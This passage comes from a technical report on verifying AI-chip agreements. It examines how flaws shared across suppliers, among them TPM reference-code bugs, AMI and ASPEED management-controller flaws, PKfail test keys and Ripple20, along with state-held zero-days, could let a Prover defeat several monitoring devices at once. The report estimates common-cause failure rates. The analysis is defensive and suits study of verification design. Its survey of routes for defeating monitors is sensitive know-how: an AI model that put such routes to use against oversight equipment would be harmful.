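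STMicroelectronics again did better, but some of its TPMs were still vulnerable. Its *Inapplicability statement of TCGVRT0010 for STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) reports that none of the company's TPMs had the memory bug. Its *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) reports that the older TPMs had the timing leak and the newer ones did not. The company had said a year earlier that its products didn't use the reference code, so its programmers had presumably made the same mistake on their own. Writing separate code protected STMicroelectronics from two reference-code bugs in two years but not from a third, which again involved timing.

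The developers of libtpms, an open-source TPM program that IBM sponsors, had already fixed the memory bug under an earlier number, CVE-2021-3746, so libtpms was not affected in 2026. That fix was public, but the reference code still had the bug five years later. Anyone who read the fix and checked whether AMD or Intel had the same problem could have found it long before those companies' customers could repair it. CERT/CC credits researchers at Intel with reporting both of the 2026 bugs.

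Repairs are slow because, as Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026) explains, a TPM update needs work from both the TPM maker and the computer maker. Some devices will never get one. STMicroelectronics has issued new firmware for two of its affected products, and for the other eight it recommends only changes to the surrounding system.

A Verifier can do much of this work itself. Whoever certifies attestation keys can block the memory bug, even on TPMs without the fix, by making a check that the Trusted Computing Group describes. For the timing leak, STMicroelectronics estimates that an attack on a typical RSA key takes about two hours, so a Verifier can refuse answers that arrive much too late. The Trusted Computing Group advises verifiers to plan to stop trusting RSA endorsement keys and use elliptic-curve ones. Where the maker has fixed the TPM, the Verifier should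 also revoke the old attestation keys, since the update doesn't invalidate a forged key that already has a certificate.

The Trusted Computing Group may eventually leave all cryptography in the reference code to an established library such as OpenSSL. An earlier switch would probably have prevented the timing leak, because ordinary builds of libtpms use OpenSSL for RSA and were unaffected. The change would also put the same library into more makers' TPMs.

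### What the certificates caught

Dedicated TPM chips are usually certified under Common Criteria, the scheme behind Janovsky and colleagues' records, typically at level EAL4+. The requirements that laboratories test them against explicitly include resistance to timing attacks. TPM-Fail recovered keys from both an STMicroelectronics chip and Intel's firmware TPM. The STMicroelectronics chip had this certification and another at level 2 of the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard, while Intel's firmware TPM had neither.

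Svenda and colleagues found 85 certification documents for TPM 2.0 products: 30 each for Infineon and STMicroelectronics, 23 for Nuvoton and two for Microsoft's virtual TPMs. AMD's firmware TPMs had no certificate, but the survey reported no timing leak in them. The sample is far too small to show that certification makes no difference, but it gives a Verifier little reason to treat a certificate as proof that a TPM doesn't leak.

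Some of the Infineon chips vulnerable to ROCA were also certified. Moghimi and colleagues describe TPM-Fail as the second time that Common Criteria evaluation had failed to deliver the promised security. The French security agency also certified Nuvoton's version 7.2.2.0, despite the random numbers that always began with a 1. That bias was harmless in practice, but Svenda and colleagues found it from about 1,000 signatures and argue that testers should have noticed it.

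The testing laboratories missed all of these flaws. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many others they found before the chips went on sale, so the record can't show how much worse uncertified TPMs would be. Several of the missed flaws were of a kind that more than one company had, which fits Littlewood's worry that testing removes one-off mistakes faster than shared ones. Laboratories work from the same list of requirements for every maker's TPM, so a test that misses a flaw in one product is likely to miss it in the next.

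Certificates can also delay repairs. Each one covers a particular firmware version, so a fix produces a version the laboratory hasn't examined. After ROCA, Infineon obtained a certificate for its corrected firmware within six months of learning about the flaw, which Svenda and colleagues call notably fast. The German security agency BSI has certified a newer Infineon TPM until February 2031, with firmware recent enough to include the fix for CVE-2025-2884 (BSI, 2026). If that firmware has one of the August 2026 bugs, a Verifier who insists on certified products will have to choose for some months between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate.

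## Firmware and parts shared by management controllers, cameras and network devices

The devices that would watch an AI chip from outside contain ordinary commercial electronics, and many brands buy these parts, or the firmware on them, from the same few companies. Most of the compromises that affected several brands of this equipment at once came from shared components, whereas the processor flaws came mostly from shared design choices.

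### Who supplies management controllers

A server's management controller, or baseboard management controller (BMC), sits on the main circuit board and has its own processor, memory and firmware. Administrators use it to restart the server, reinstall software and read sensors. *A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, notes that AI data centres rely on BMCs to monitor chip temperatures and power consumption. A Verifier might therefore want to use them as power sensors, since they are already in place. However, whoever takes over a BMC can tamper with the server as well as the readings, because a BMC can also rewrite the server's start-up firmware.

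Taipei Times (2025) reports that a rack of NVIDIA's GB300 AI chips typically has 71 management controllers, up from 15 in a rack of the older H100 chips. A year later the number per rack had reached 120, according to Liu in *Nuvoton BMC demand grows as per-rack chip count rises to 120*.

The Taiwanese company ASPEED dominates the market for management controller chips, DIGITIMES reports. IMPO's *ASPEED Technology Inc* adds that ASPEED bought Broadcom's server-management chip business in 2016, which removed one of the alternatives. Nuvoton makes controller chips as well as the TPMs that leaked timing information, so a Verifier who pairs a TPM with a management controller could end up with two products from one company.

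The firmware market is also concentrated. AMI, an American company, sells controller firmware called MegaRAC to server makers, who ship it under their own brands. SecurityWeek lists eleven companies whose devices include AMI's controller software, including Dell, HPE and NVIDIA as well as Huawei, Inspur and Lenovo. If the United States and China each insisted on servers from their own companies, both could still be running AMI's firmware.

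### A flaw in AMI's firmware

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in how MegaRAC checks who is logging in. It let an attacker who could reach the controller's management interface, over the network or from the server itself, gain administrator access without a password.

Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that the researchers confirmed the flaw on HPE and Asus servers by running the firmware, and on an ASRock Rack device by reading the code. Lenovo published a fix for its own servers, which brings the total to four confirmed brands out of the eleven on SecurityWeek's list, or 36%. This is a minimum, since nobody has shown that the other seven are unaffected, and Eclypsium expected the flaw to affect more than a dozen manufacturers.

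The 2025 disclosure was Eclypsium's third set of MegaRAC flaws in 27 months. The first set consisted of three flaws published in December 2022 and two more at the end of January 2023, and the second consisted of two published in July 2023. The 2025 flaw closely resembled one from 2023 that customers of several brands had depended on AMI to repair. AMI did repair it, but Eclypsium couldn't tell whether the repair was incomplete or a later change had reintroduced the flaw.

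In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list. The attacks on TEEs and TPMs described earlier were researchers' demonstrations, so this listing is stronger evidence that attackers exploit flaws shared between brands.

AMI sent its fix to the server makers, each maker had to build it into an update for its own models, and owners then had to take servers offline to install it. Two brands that share a supplier may therefore fix the same vulnerability months apart, and in the meantime attackers can use the first brand's update to find it in the second brand's products.

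A Prover who owns the servers already administers their controllers and doesn't need a flaw to log in. The flaw would matter if the Verifier had locked the Prover out to use the controllers as monitoring devices, because it would give the Prover control again. Buying a second brand that also uses AMI firmware wouldn't prevent this. Having many controllers in a rack would add little protection either, since Eclypsium warns that an attacker on the management network could send commands to every other controller on the same segment.

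### A flaw in ASPEED's chips

Some of the overlap is in the chips that run the firmware. Andrew Jeffery, Benjamin Herrenschmidt and three colleagues found several connections in two ASPEED controller chips, the AST2400 and AST2500, that let the server's main processor read and write the controller's memory. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019) explains that ASPEED built most of these connections deliberately, so that developers could rescue a controller with broken firmware or run the hardware with no firmware at all. Five of the eight weaknesses in the disclosure were open whenever the chip powered up.

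The flaw affected the AMI, Supermicro and open-source OpenBMC firmware families. It appeared in servers with Intel-compatible processors and in servers with IBM POWER processors. A buyer could have chosen different processors and firmware for two servers and still had the same flaw in both, because the controller chips came from one company.

This is one of the worst flaws in the record for verification. Anyone with administrator rights on the server could use it to replace the firmware of the controller that monitors it. The replacement would be hard to detect, because these controllers might not check their own firmware at start-up. The flaw creates two routes to joint compromise, because different brands share a component and each controller's security depends on that of the server it monitors.

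The fix was to disable the connections in firmware, sometimes on both the controller and the server. One of the settings for this stopped the server from writing to the controller's memory but not from reading it. OpenBMC left the fix off unless each server model's maintainers turned it on, because some models use the connections legitimately. A Verifier who checked only the firmware's version number would therefore not know whether a given server was safe.

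NVD's *CVE-2019-6260 Detail* lists all eight weaknesses under one vulnerability number. Supermicro listed affected models in its X10 and X11 product lines, but the discoverers' disclosure names firmware families instead of server brands, so it does not show how many brands were affected. The discoverers had not examined other chips.

### PKfail

Secure Boot lets a computer start only software with an approved signature. Whoever holds the private half of its master key, the Platform Key, can change the list of approved signers and so approve any software. AMI, which also supplies ordinary start-up firmware to computer makers, included test keys in its reference code and expected each maker to replace them. Many makers shipped products with the test keys still in place, even though the certificates were marked "DO NOT TRUST".

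*PKfail* (2024), a report from Binarly, another firmware-security company, says that the company's researchers found the private half of one such key in source code posted publicly on GitHub. A four-character password protected the key file. Anyone with that key and privileged access to an affected computer could bypass Secure Boot.

Binarly then searched its collection of firmware images from the previous decade, which contained 80,000 images according to *PKfail* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2024). More than 10% contained a test key, as did 8% of the images from the most recent four years. Binarly found 22 different keys and almost 850 affected devices. The affected images dated from May 2012 to June 2024.

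The five most common keys appeared in products from nine makers: Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, HP, Intel, Lenovo, Samsung and Supermicro. The leaked key, which first appeared in April 2018, matches one that Binarly found in 364 products from seven of these makers. These products included gaming laptops and server boards.

The common-cause fraction can depend heavily on whether one counts makers or products. Binarly names eight major makers whose firmware it searched, and six of them (75%) had shipped at least one of the five most common keys. But only about a tenth of the images contained any test key. If a Verifier had found a test key in one product and then picked another maker's product at random, the chance that it also had one would have been nearer 10% than 75%. A Prover who chooses which models to buy could get products with test keys much more often than random selection would.

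After the disclosure, Binarly let the public upload firmware for checking. Matrosov and Pagani report that 791 of 10,095 images, just under 8%, contained untrusted keys, and that the affected devices were as varied as cash machines and voting machines. The uploads also included 61 images with a test key from Insyde, a rival firmware supplier. Insyde's customers had therefore made the same mistake as AMI's customers, who shared a different component.

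Management controllers had a similar problem. Supermicro used a test key in the chain of signatures that protects its controller firmware. The company rejected a report of the problem, arguing among other things that the key had never leaked. Matrosov and Pagani agree that the key had not leaked, but dispute that a test key has the same protection as a production key.

PKfail is less damaging to a Verifier than the theft of an attestation key, because software that got past Secure Boot would normally still change the attested measurements. The danger is greater for a monitoring device that has Secure Boot but no remote attestation.

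Lenovo's customers had learned of the same problem in 2016, as CVE-2016-5247. The number of affected images fell between 2017 and 2020 and then rose again. Binarly had already found in 2023 that several makers were using private keys from Intel's reference code for Boot Guard, a feature that checks the start-up firmware itself. That mistake is harder to correct because makers fuse a fingerprint of the Boot Guard key into the hardware (Binarly 2025). Reference material thus spread bad keys just as the TPM reference code spread bugs.

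### Ripple20

Devices on a network need software that breaks data into packets and reassembles it. Treck, a small American company, has licensed such software to makers of embedded devices for more than two decades. In June 2020 the security firm JSOF announced 19 flaws in Treck's software and named them Ripple20. The worst could let a remote attacker run code on a device without logging in.

CERT/CC published the status of each company it had contacted, marking 24 as affected, 22 as not affected and about 40 as unknown. Two of the 24 are Treck itself and Zuken Elmic, which sells a sister version of the software, so the other 22 are brands that inherited the flaws. They include Cisco, HPE and Aruba, which make network equipment, and Schneider Electric and Eaton, which make power equipment for data centres. Half of the brands with a known status were affected, but this isn't a fair estimate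 for the whole industry, since CERT/CC had reason to suspect many of the companies it contacted.

CISA's *Treck TCP/IP Stack (Update I)* links to advisories from 17 affected companies, eight of which are missing from CERT/CC's affected list. Together, the two lists contain 30 brands. CISA added the last, the Japanese company IDEC, in September 2024, more than four years after the flaws were announced. At the time of the announcement in June 2020, TechCentral.ie's *Critical flaws in embedded TCP/IP library impact millions of IoT devices* reported about 15 confirmed companies out of roughly 100 that might be affected. A Verifier who counted the affected brands then would have found about half of those now known.

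CERT/CC's list also shows that two products can contain the same library and share none of its flaws. Of the 19 flaws, CERT/CC marks three as affecting Intel, eight Mitsubishi Electric and one Ricoh. None of Intel's three affected Mitsubishi Electric or Ricoh. Companies had licensed different versions, switched on different functions or altered the code. For many other brands CERT/CC marks all 19, but several of those companies sent CERT/CC no statement, so the entries may repeat Treck's own list.

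Green Hills Software, which sold a modified version of the network software, said its operating system kept that software separate from the system's core, which made the flaws far less severe. Sharing a component therefore sets an upper limit on the overlap, and the actual overlap depends on the component's version, its settings and the rest of the system.

Intel's case is the closest to a monitoring device, because TechCentral.ie reports that Intel used Treck's code in the firmware that lets administrators manage PCs remotely. One of the three flaws that affected Intel, CVE-2020-11899, has been on the US agency CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities since March 2022, according to GCVE (2020). This conflicts with CISA's Ripple20 advisory, last revised in 2024, in which the agency still states that it knows of no public exploitation.

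### Cameras under other names

Cameras can overlap more completely, because some companies sell whole cameras made by another company under their own brands. Hikvision and Dahua, two large Chinese manufacturers, both supply such cameras. A flaw in the original firmware can then reach every brand, and a buyer who compared only brand names would count one supplier as several. For verification, this is evidence that correlated compromise is possible, but it doesn't give a figure for β.

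Cameras and management controllers can share suppliers too. According to IMPO's profile, ASPEED also sells a processor that stitches images from several lenses into a 360-degree view. An inspector who chose a panoramic camera to watch a server, partly to avoid relying on the server's own controller, might find ASPEED chips in both. The chips are different products, so a shared supplier alone doesn't imply a shared flaw.

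### Finding the overlap in advance

In the four cases with published advisories, buyers could learn little from the brand about who had made the part that failed. A bill of materials, which lists all the hardware or software components in a product, would have helped more in some cases than in others.

| Case | What the products shared | Known extent | Access needed | What a bill of materials would have shown |
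|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-54085 | AMI's controller firmware | 4 brands confirmed, of 11 known users | Reach to the management interface | The shared firmware |
| CVE-2019-6260 | ASPEED's controller chips | 3 firmware families | Administrator rights on the server | The shared chip, but not whether the connections were open |
| PKfail | Test keys from AMI | At least 9 makers | Privileged access and the private key | Probably nothing, since such lists name parts and not keys |
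| Ripple20 | Treck's network software | At least 30 brands | Network access | The shared library, if every maker used the same name for it |

The condition in the last row is serious. CISA gives seven other names for Treck's software, including Kasago, Quadnet and GHNET v2. Tenable's *Ripple20* reports that device makers had reused and repurposed it for over twenty years. JSOF's chief executive, Shlomi Oberman, told CyberScoop that it was very hard to find out who had got the code from whom, and that some of the companies no longer existed. A Verifier comparing two lists would need to know each component's origin as well as its name.

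Inspecting the products can fill some of the gaps. A buyer who opened a server could read ASPEED's name on the controller chip, and ASPEED's programming guide described the risky connections before they had a vulnerability number. Eclypsium points out that AMI's firmware isn't encrypted, so researchers can inspect it. PKfail was easier to spot, since a search for "DO NOT TRUST" would find many of the keys. The Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates, introduced such a search in 2019, but the search missed keys stored in compressed form. For Ripple20, SANS, a security training organisation, noted that suppliers had released scripts to detect the software over a network.

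A Verifier could combine these methods by requiring a full bill of materials for each device, checking samples against it and comparing signing keys between every pair of devices. This would have exposed most of the overlap in the four cases before anyone knew of a flaw. It wouldn't catch cases where separate suppliers make the same mistake, as with Insyde's test keys.

It is uncertain how far these cases apply to an AI agreement, because no purpose-built treaty monitoring devices have been deployed yet. The equipment above comes from makers who compete on price and have a strong incentive to buy common parts. A government that commissioned its own network tap could pay for separate firmware and keep a record of every component. But it would also be ordering small numbers, probably to a deadline, which would make an existing controller chip and a licensed network library attractive. The cases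 are also better evidence about overlap among monitoring devices than about overlap between a monitoring device and the AI chip it monitors. For example, CERT/CC lists NVIDIA as unaffected by Ripple20, so an NVIDIA chip beside a Cisco switch with Treck's software would not have shared those flaws.

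## Who finds the flaws, and one adversary against several suppliers

On the shared-adversary route, a Prover collects a separate flaw for each device and keeps these flaws secret until it needs them. States rarely disclose which flaws they hold, so most of the public evidence on this route comes from leaks.

### One agency, several makers

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on an internal CIA history of the company and on recollections collected by the West German intelligence service, the BND. According to these records, the CIA and the BND secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970, weakened its ciphers, and sold the machines to more than 100 governments, whose messages they could then read. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. In November 2020 a Swiss parliamentary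 committee confirmed that foreign intelligence services had owned the company and found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

The evidence about Omnisec, Crypto AG's smaller Swiss rival, is much weaker. SRF reported in November 2020 that Omnisec had also sold manipulated devices, including some to Swiss federal agencies. A cryptographer who had advised the company told SRF that US intelligence had approached Omnisec through him in 1989. Nobody has published an internal history like the CIA's, so the claims of manipulation and American involvement still rest on press reports. If they are correct, a government that bought from both companies as a precaution may have gained no extra security.

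The owner planted these flaws, which is easier than finding existing ones. A Prover whose government controls its chip industry could plant flaws in chips from two domestic suppliers at once. According to The Washington Post, the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, apparently because they suspected its Western ties. Similar suspicion would help a Verifier only if the Verifier could refuse chips from the Prover's domestic suppliers.

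In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools for firewalls made by Cisco, Fortinet, Juniper, WatchGuard and the Chinese company Topsec. Cisco confirmed that it had not known about one of the flaws in its products and had fixed another in 2011. Fortinet confirmed a flaw in firmware from before August 2012. Juniper said the code aimed at its firewalls did not exploit a vulnerability in its software.

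The security company Kaspersky linked the tools to a hacking group that many researchers identify with the US National Security Agency (NSA), and The Intercept matched a string in the files with a document from Edward Snowden. The US government has not confirmed the link. The newest files dated from 2013, so someone had probably held the previously unknown Cisco flaw for about three years.

The leak is the best public evidence that one actor can hold tools against several competing makers at the same time. The Cisco and Fortinet exploits used separate errors in separate code, so they add nothing to β. The leak also contains only the tools that were built, not a count of the firewalls the same actor tried and failed to break, so it can't provide a success rate.

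### Separate flaws in the joint probability

The shared-adversary route affects the second term of the formula for joint compromise, which covers two separate causes. That term assumes that the two defeats are independent. But a Prover who has defeated one device has shown that it has good researchers and a budget, so its chance of defeating the other is higher than the Verifier first thought.

Eckhardt and Lee's model covers this if adversaries take the place of inputs. If p is a given adversary's chance of defeating either device, then averaging over the adversaries that the Verifier might face gives:

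P(both fall) = E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

Suppose one Prover in five is highly capable and has a 40% chance of compromising each device, while the others have a 2.5% chance. The average chance is 10%, so if the compromises were independent, the chance of compromising both devices would be 1%. It is actually 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.000625, or about 3.3%. This is nearly as high as the 3.5% that β = 0.3 gave for the same average, even though the two devices have no flaw in common.

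If the Verifier knows that it faces a highly capable state, the average no longer matters. The Prover can compromise each device with a probability of 40% and both with a probability of 16%. A β of 0.1 raises the latter only to 17%, so the strength of each device matters more than the overlap between them. Adding a device from an unrelated supplier still helps, because the Prover then needs another flaw. It would compromise all three devices in 6.4% of cases.

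Writing the second exploit may not take long. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the US research organisation RAND, found that turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. The data cover software, and attacks on chips can take far more work. The adversary would also have to find a suitable flaw and keep it secret.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

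A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker doesn't know about. Anyone keeping one secret loses that advantage if someone else finds and reports the same flaw, which researchers call a rediscovery or collision. The two main studies measured rediscovery in very different ways.

Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. After a year, others had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. CyberScoop reports that the share was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but about a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5 years. They found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted whether it would last.

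*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the OpenSSL library. It counted a rediscovery when two different parties had reported the same flaw.

| Study | What counts as a rediscovery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | An outsider finds and discloses a flaw in a private stockpile | 5.7% in one year, 40% over 14 years |
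| Herr and colleagues, all products | Two parties report the same flaw | 12.7% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | Same | 10.8% |
| Firefox | Same | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 | Same | 21.9% |

Only the RAND figure of 5.7% is a yearly rate. The others give the share of flaws in a set of records that a second party also reported, so they don't show that Android flaws are four times as likely to surface in a given year. An earlier version of *Taking Stock* gave somewhat higher rates for Chrome and Firefox. In the revision, the researchers removed duplicates that Google's automatic testing software had generated and repeat reports from the same person. They also dropped a section on what the rates implied for the NSA's stockpile, which had suggested that rediscovery might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

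The people looking for flaws differ as well. Many people search Chrome and Android, often with similar tools and for rewards, and they report what they find. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month of the first report. BUSBY's developers wanted flaws they could use for a long time, and may have been better at finding ones that others would miss. A flaw that survives its first months may also be one that few people can find, which would explain why RAND's rediscovery rate reaches only 40% after 14 years, when a constant 5.7% a year would give about 56%.

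Both studies miss flaws that a second party finds and keeps secret. RAND could compare BUSBY's stockpile with public disclosures, but not with the stockpiles of other governments. The Shadow Brokers leak offers a small check. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in it. They warn against relying on the resulting 20% figure, because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the leak represents.

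Neither study covers hardware, and Meltdown suggests that an average yearly rate may describe hardware badly. As far as the public record shows, nobody found Meltdown for more than twenty years. Then, in 2017, Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero and teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology found it independently. In July of that year, the researcher Anders Fogh had blogged about an unsuccessful attempt at the same idea. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, also went unnoticed for years before Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other.

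In cases like these, discovery seems to depend on an idea spreading among researchers, after which several people may find the flaw almost at once. A Prover can't rely on a flaw staying secret for another year because it stayed secret for the last one. A maker that receives one report of a hardware flaw should assume that others know about it too.

### How long a pair of secret flaws lasts

The rediscovery rate matters because a Prover on the shared-adversary route must keep two flaws secret. If others find and report each flaw independently at a yearly rate r, the chance that both remain secret after t years is (1 − r)²ᵗ.

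| Yearly rediscovery rate | One flaw still secret after 3 years | Both flaws still secret after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 84% | 70% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% |
| 50% | 13% | 2% |

At RAND's rate, a state could assemble its pair of flaws slowly and have a good chance of using it years later. At 50%, it would have to find replacements constantly. The higher rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for this kind of hardware. A flaw common to both devices would be no safer from discovery, because researchers studying either product could find it, but the Prover would need only one successful search.

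When a second party discovers a flaw, the flaw is no longer secret, but it can remain a threat because some flaws can't be repaired and keys copied before a repair can still work afterward. A second discovery therefore helps the Verifier only if the finder reports the flaw, the maker can repair it, and the Verifier then stops accepting old keys.

The rediscovery rate also affects how many flaws governments keep secret. The United States uses an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell a maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, the members of such a process would seldom vote to disclose, even if they all acted in good faith. A Prover has even less reason to disclose a flaw in the device that monitors it.

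### What AI has changed

Intel's TDX, the TEE that protects whole virtual machines, has had three published outside reviews, so the results of the third, which was partly AI-assisted, can be compared with those of the first two. Google Project Zero (2023) and Google's cloud division found 10 vulnerabilities in the first version before release. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes six more, found in version 1.5 over four months. Google examined version 1.5 again in 2025 with Intel's help, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports another five.

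This sequence of reviews doesn't provide a rediscovery rate, because Intel had fixed the earlier flaws before the last team began. It does show that a TEE can still have serious flaws after an expert review, either because the reviewers missed them or because later code introduced them. The worst problems in the last two reviews concerned live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. Microsoft's team found a way to forge attestations through it. Google's team found that a malicious host could switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode while importing it and read everything inside.

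Google's team used its Gemini models to search the code for places where a Spectre attack might leak data. The models checked 97 functions in about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates, and many others were wrong about which memory was secret. The reviewers spent about three days checking the reports and were left with 16 plausible weaknesses. Intel had already protected nine, five were new, and two would matter only on processors that behave differently from Intel's. Intel assigned three CVEs to the five new weaknesses, so this search supplied three of the review's five vulnerabilities, though not the most serious.

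The nine weaknesses that Intel had already fixed don't establish a high rediscovery rate, because the test wasn't blind. The source code contained the protective instructions, and the researchers had asked Gemini to check for them, so the fixes may have pointed the model to the weaknesses. The report also omits how many fixed weaknesses the models missed.

AI was less effective at finding other kinds of bug. Gemini produced convincing reports of memory errors, and checking them took most of the effort. It sometimes overlooked a safety check on the line before the code it criticised. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which later models have far surpassed, so these results understate what a well-equipped Prover could do in late 2026. The Prover could also run the same search, because the version Google reviewed was public at the time, according to Valamehr (2026) in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*.

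In March 2025, Microsoft reported that its researchers had used an AI assistant to help find 20 previously unknown flaws in GRUB2, U-Boot and Barebox, three open-source programs that start a computer's operating system. After finding bugs in GRUB2, they looked for similar ones in the other two, which share some of its code. Monitoring devices often use U-Boot, and so does OpenBMC, the open-source firmware for management controllers. Once somebody has found a bug in one maker's firmware, AI can make it easier to look for the same mistake elsewhere, which reduces the extra work of attacking a second product. *ProcReverser* may do the same for processors.

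The number of published flaws has also risen sharply, though it is harder to say how much of the rise is due to AI. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities (Kovacs, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, 2026), compared with 70 vulnerabilities patched in May (SecurityWeek, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, 2026). The November flaws included critical ones in Intel's TDX software, nine months after the results of Google's review, and some of the fixes were not yet available. But November may simply be a busy month, since Intel alone had more than 80 vulnerabilities in November 2024 (SecurityWeek, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, 2024). Many of AMD's flaws in 2026 were in graphics products.

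The link to AI is clearer for software. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft credits AI with helping to find so many bugs. A year earlier, the company averaged around 100 patches a month. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) puts reported vulnerabilities across the industry 114% above the total for all of 2025. Of the roughly 95,000 that had received a CVE number by November, only 217 had been added to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. About 44% of these were in edge devices, such as firewalls, and IT-management products, which resemble the equipment that would monitor an AI chip.

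Faster discovery by makers shortens the time a Prover's hidden flaws stay usable, while faster discovery by the Prover makes those flaws easier to replace. If both sides use similar AI models, they may also find the same flaws, which would raise the rediscovery rate. The balance probably depends on how quickly flaws can be fixed. Software makers can fix a bug within weeks, but fixes to TPM and controller firmware take months to reach owners, and some chip flaws are permanent, so AI is more likely to favour the Prover in the hardware that matters for verification.

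A fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. DonanımHaber's *AMD Ryzen işlemcilerde ciddi TPM açığı keşfedildi* says that in May AMD sent computer makers its fixes for the two TPM reference code bugs disclosed in August 2026, and that some motherboard makers released the fixes in June. Anyone who compared the old and new firmware, a task AI tools are well suited to, could have learned of the bugs about two months before they were made public.

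### Signature algorithms that every supplier uses

Different suppliers use the same standard signature methods. The widely used TEEs from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sign attestations with ECDSA, and TPMs use ECDSA or RSA. Monitoring devices would probably sign their readings with the same methods. Buying from different makers doesn't protect against a weakness in the mathematics of a signature method, because the method is a shared design choice. For such a weakness, β would be 1 for any two devices that rely on the affected method.

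In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and have not disclosed their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

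The statement establishes that the two companies, working separately with AI, found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in the same few months. The companies warn that other laboratories are making progress too. The statement isn't evidence that anyone can forge attestations, because it doesn't name any algorithm or say whether the weaknesses concern signatures, encryption or key exchange. It also doesn't say that the two companies found the same weakness.

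The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about this.

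A practical break in a signature method would be worse for a Verifier than most of the hardware flaws. A Prover who could work out private keys from public ones, as with ROCA, could forge statements from the AI chip and the monitoring device on an ordinary computer, without access to either device. Makers also sign firmware updates, often with the same methods, so the Prover might be able to install false firmware, and the Verifier could no longer trust updates as a way to repair a device. Some chips check those signatures with code fixed in the hardware, which the maker can't replace.

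Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Chips and monitoring devices already installed in a Prover's data centre may take much longer, and some may never be able to change. For new equipment, a Verifier could ask each device to sign every statement with two methods based on different mathematics, and accept the statement only if both signatures are valid, so that a forger would have to break both methods.

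New methods need the same caution. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. No production system used HAWK, so the discovery compromised nobody's security. NIST's post-quantum standards already include ML-DSA, a signature scheme based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which is based on hash functions. A treaty could require a signature of each kind, but this would mean larger signatures and more computation for small devices.

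## Estimating the common-cause fraction from the record

Plant engineers estimate β from maintenance records by comparing how often one cause disabled both a piece of equipment and its backup with how often equipment failed alone. The same calculation works for the security flaws described so far, but the counts are much smaller and harder to interpret.

### The estimator

Take two components. Let n₁ be the number of events that hit exactly one of them and n₂ the number that hit both. An event that hits both produces two component failures, so there are n₁ + 2n₂ failures in all, and 2n₂ of them had a shared cause:

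β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) traces this formula to a 1988 US nuclear guide and applies it to oil and gas installations. If ten events each hit only one component and one event hits both, β is 2/12, or 17%, because the shared event counts as two of the twelve component failures. Some published tables instead give the share of events that hit both, which here is 1/11, or 9%.

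A test of several makers is a test of every pair of them. If an event hits k of n makers, both members fell in k(k − 1)/2 pairs and one member fell in k(n − k) pairs. Putting these counts into the formula gives:

β = k(k − 1) / [k(n − k) + k(k − 1)] = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

If k of n makers have a flaw, then once one of them is found to have it, k − 1 of the other n − 1 have it too. The fraction (k − 1)/(n − 1) is 0 when the flaw affects a single maker and 1 when it affects every maker.

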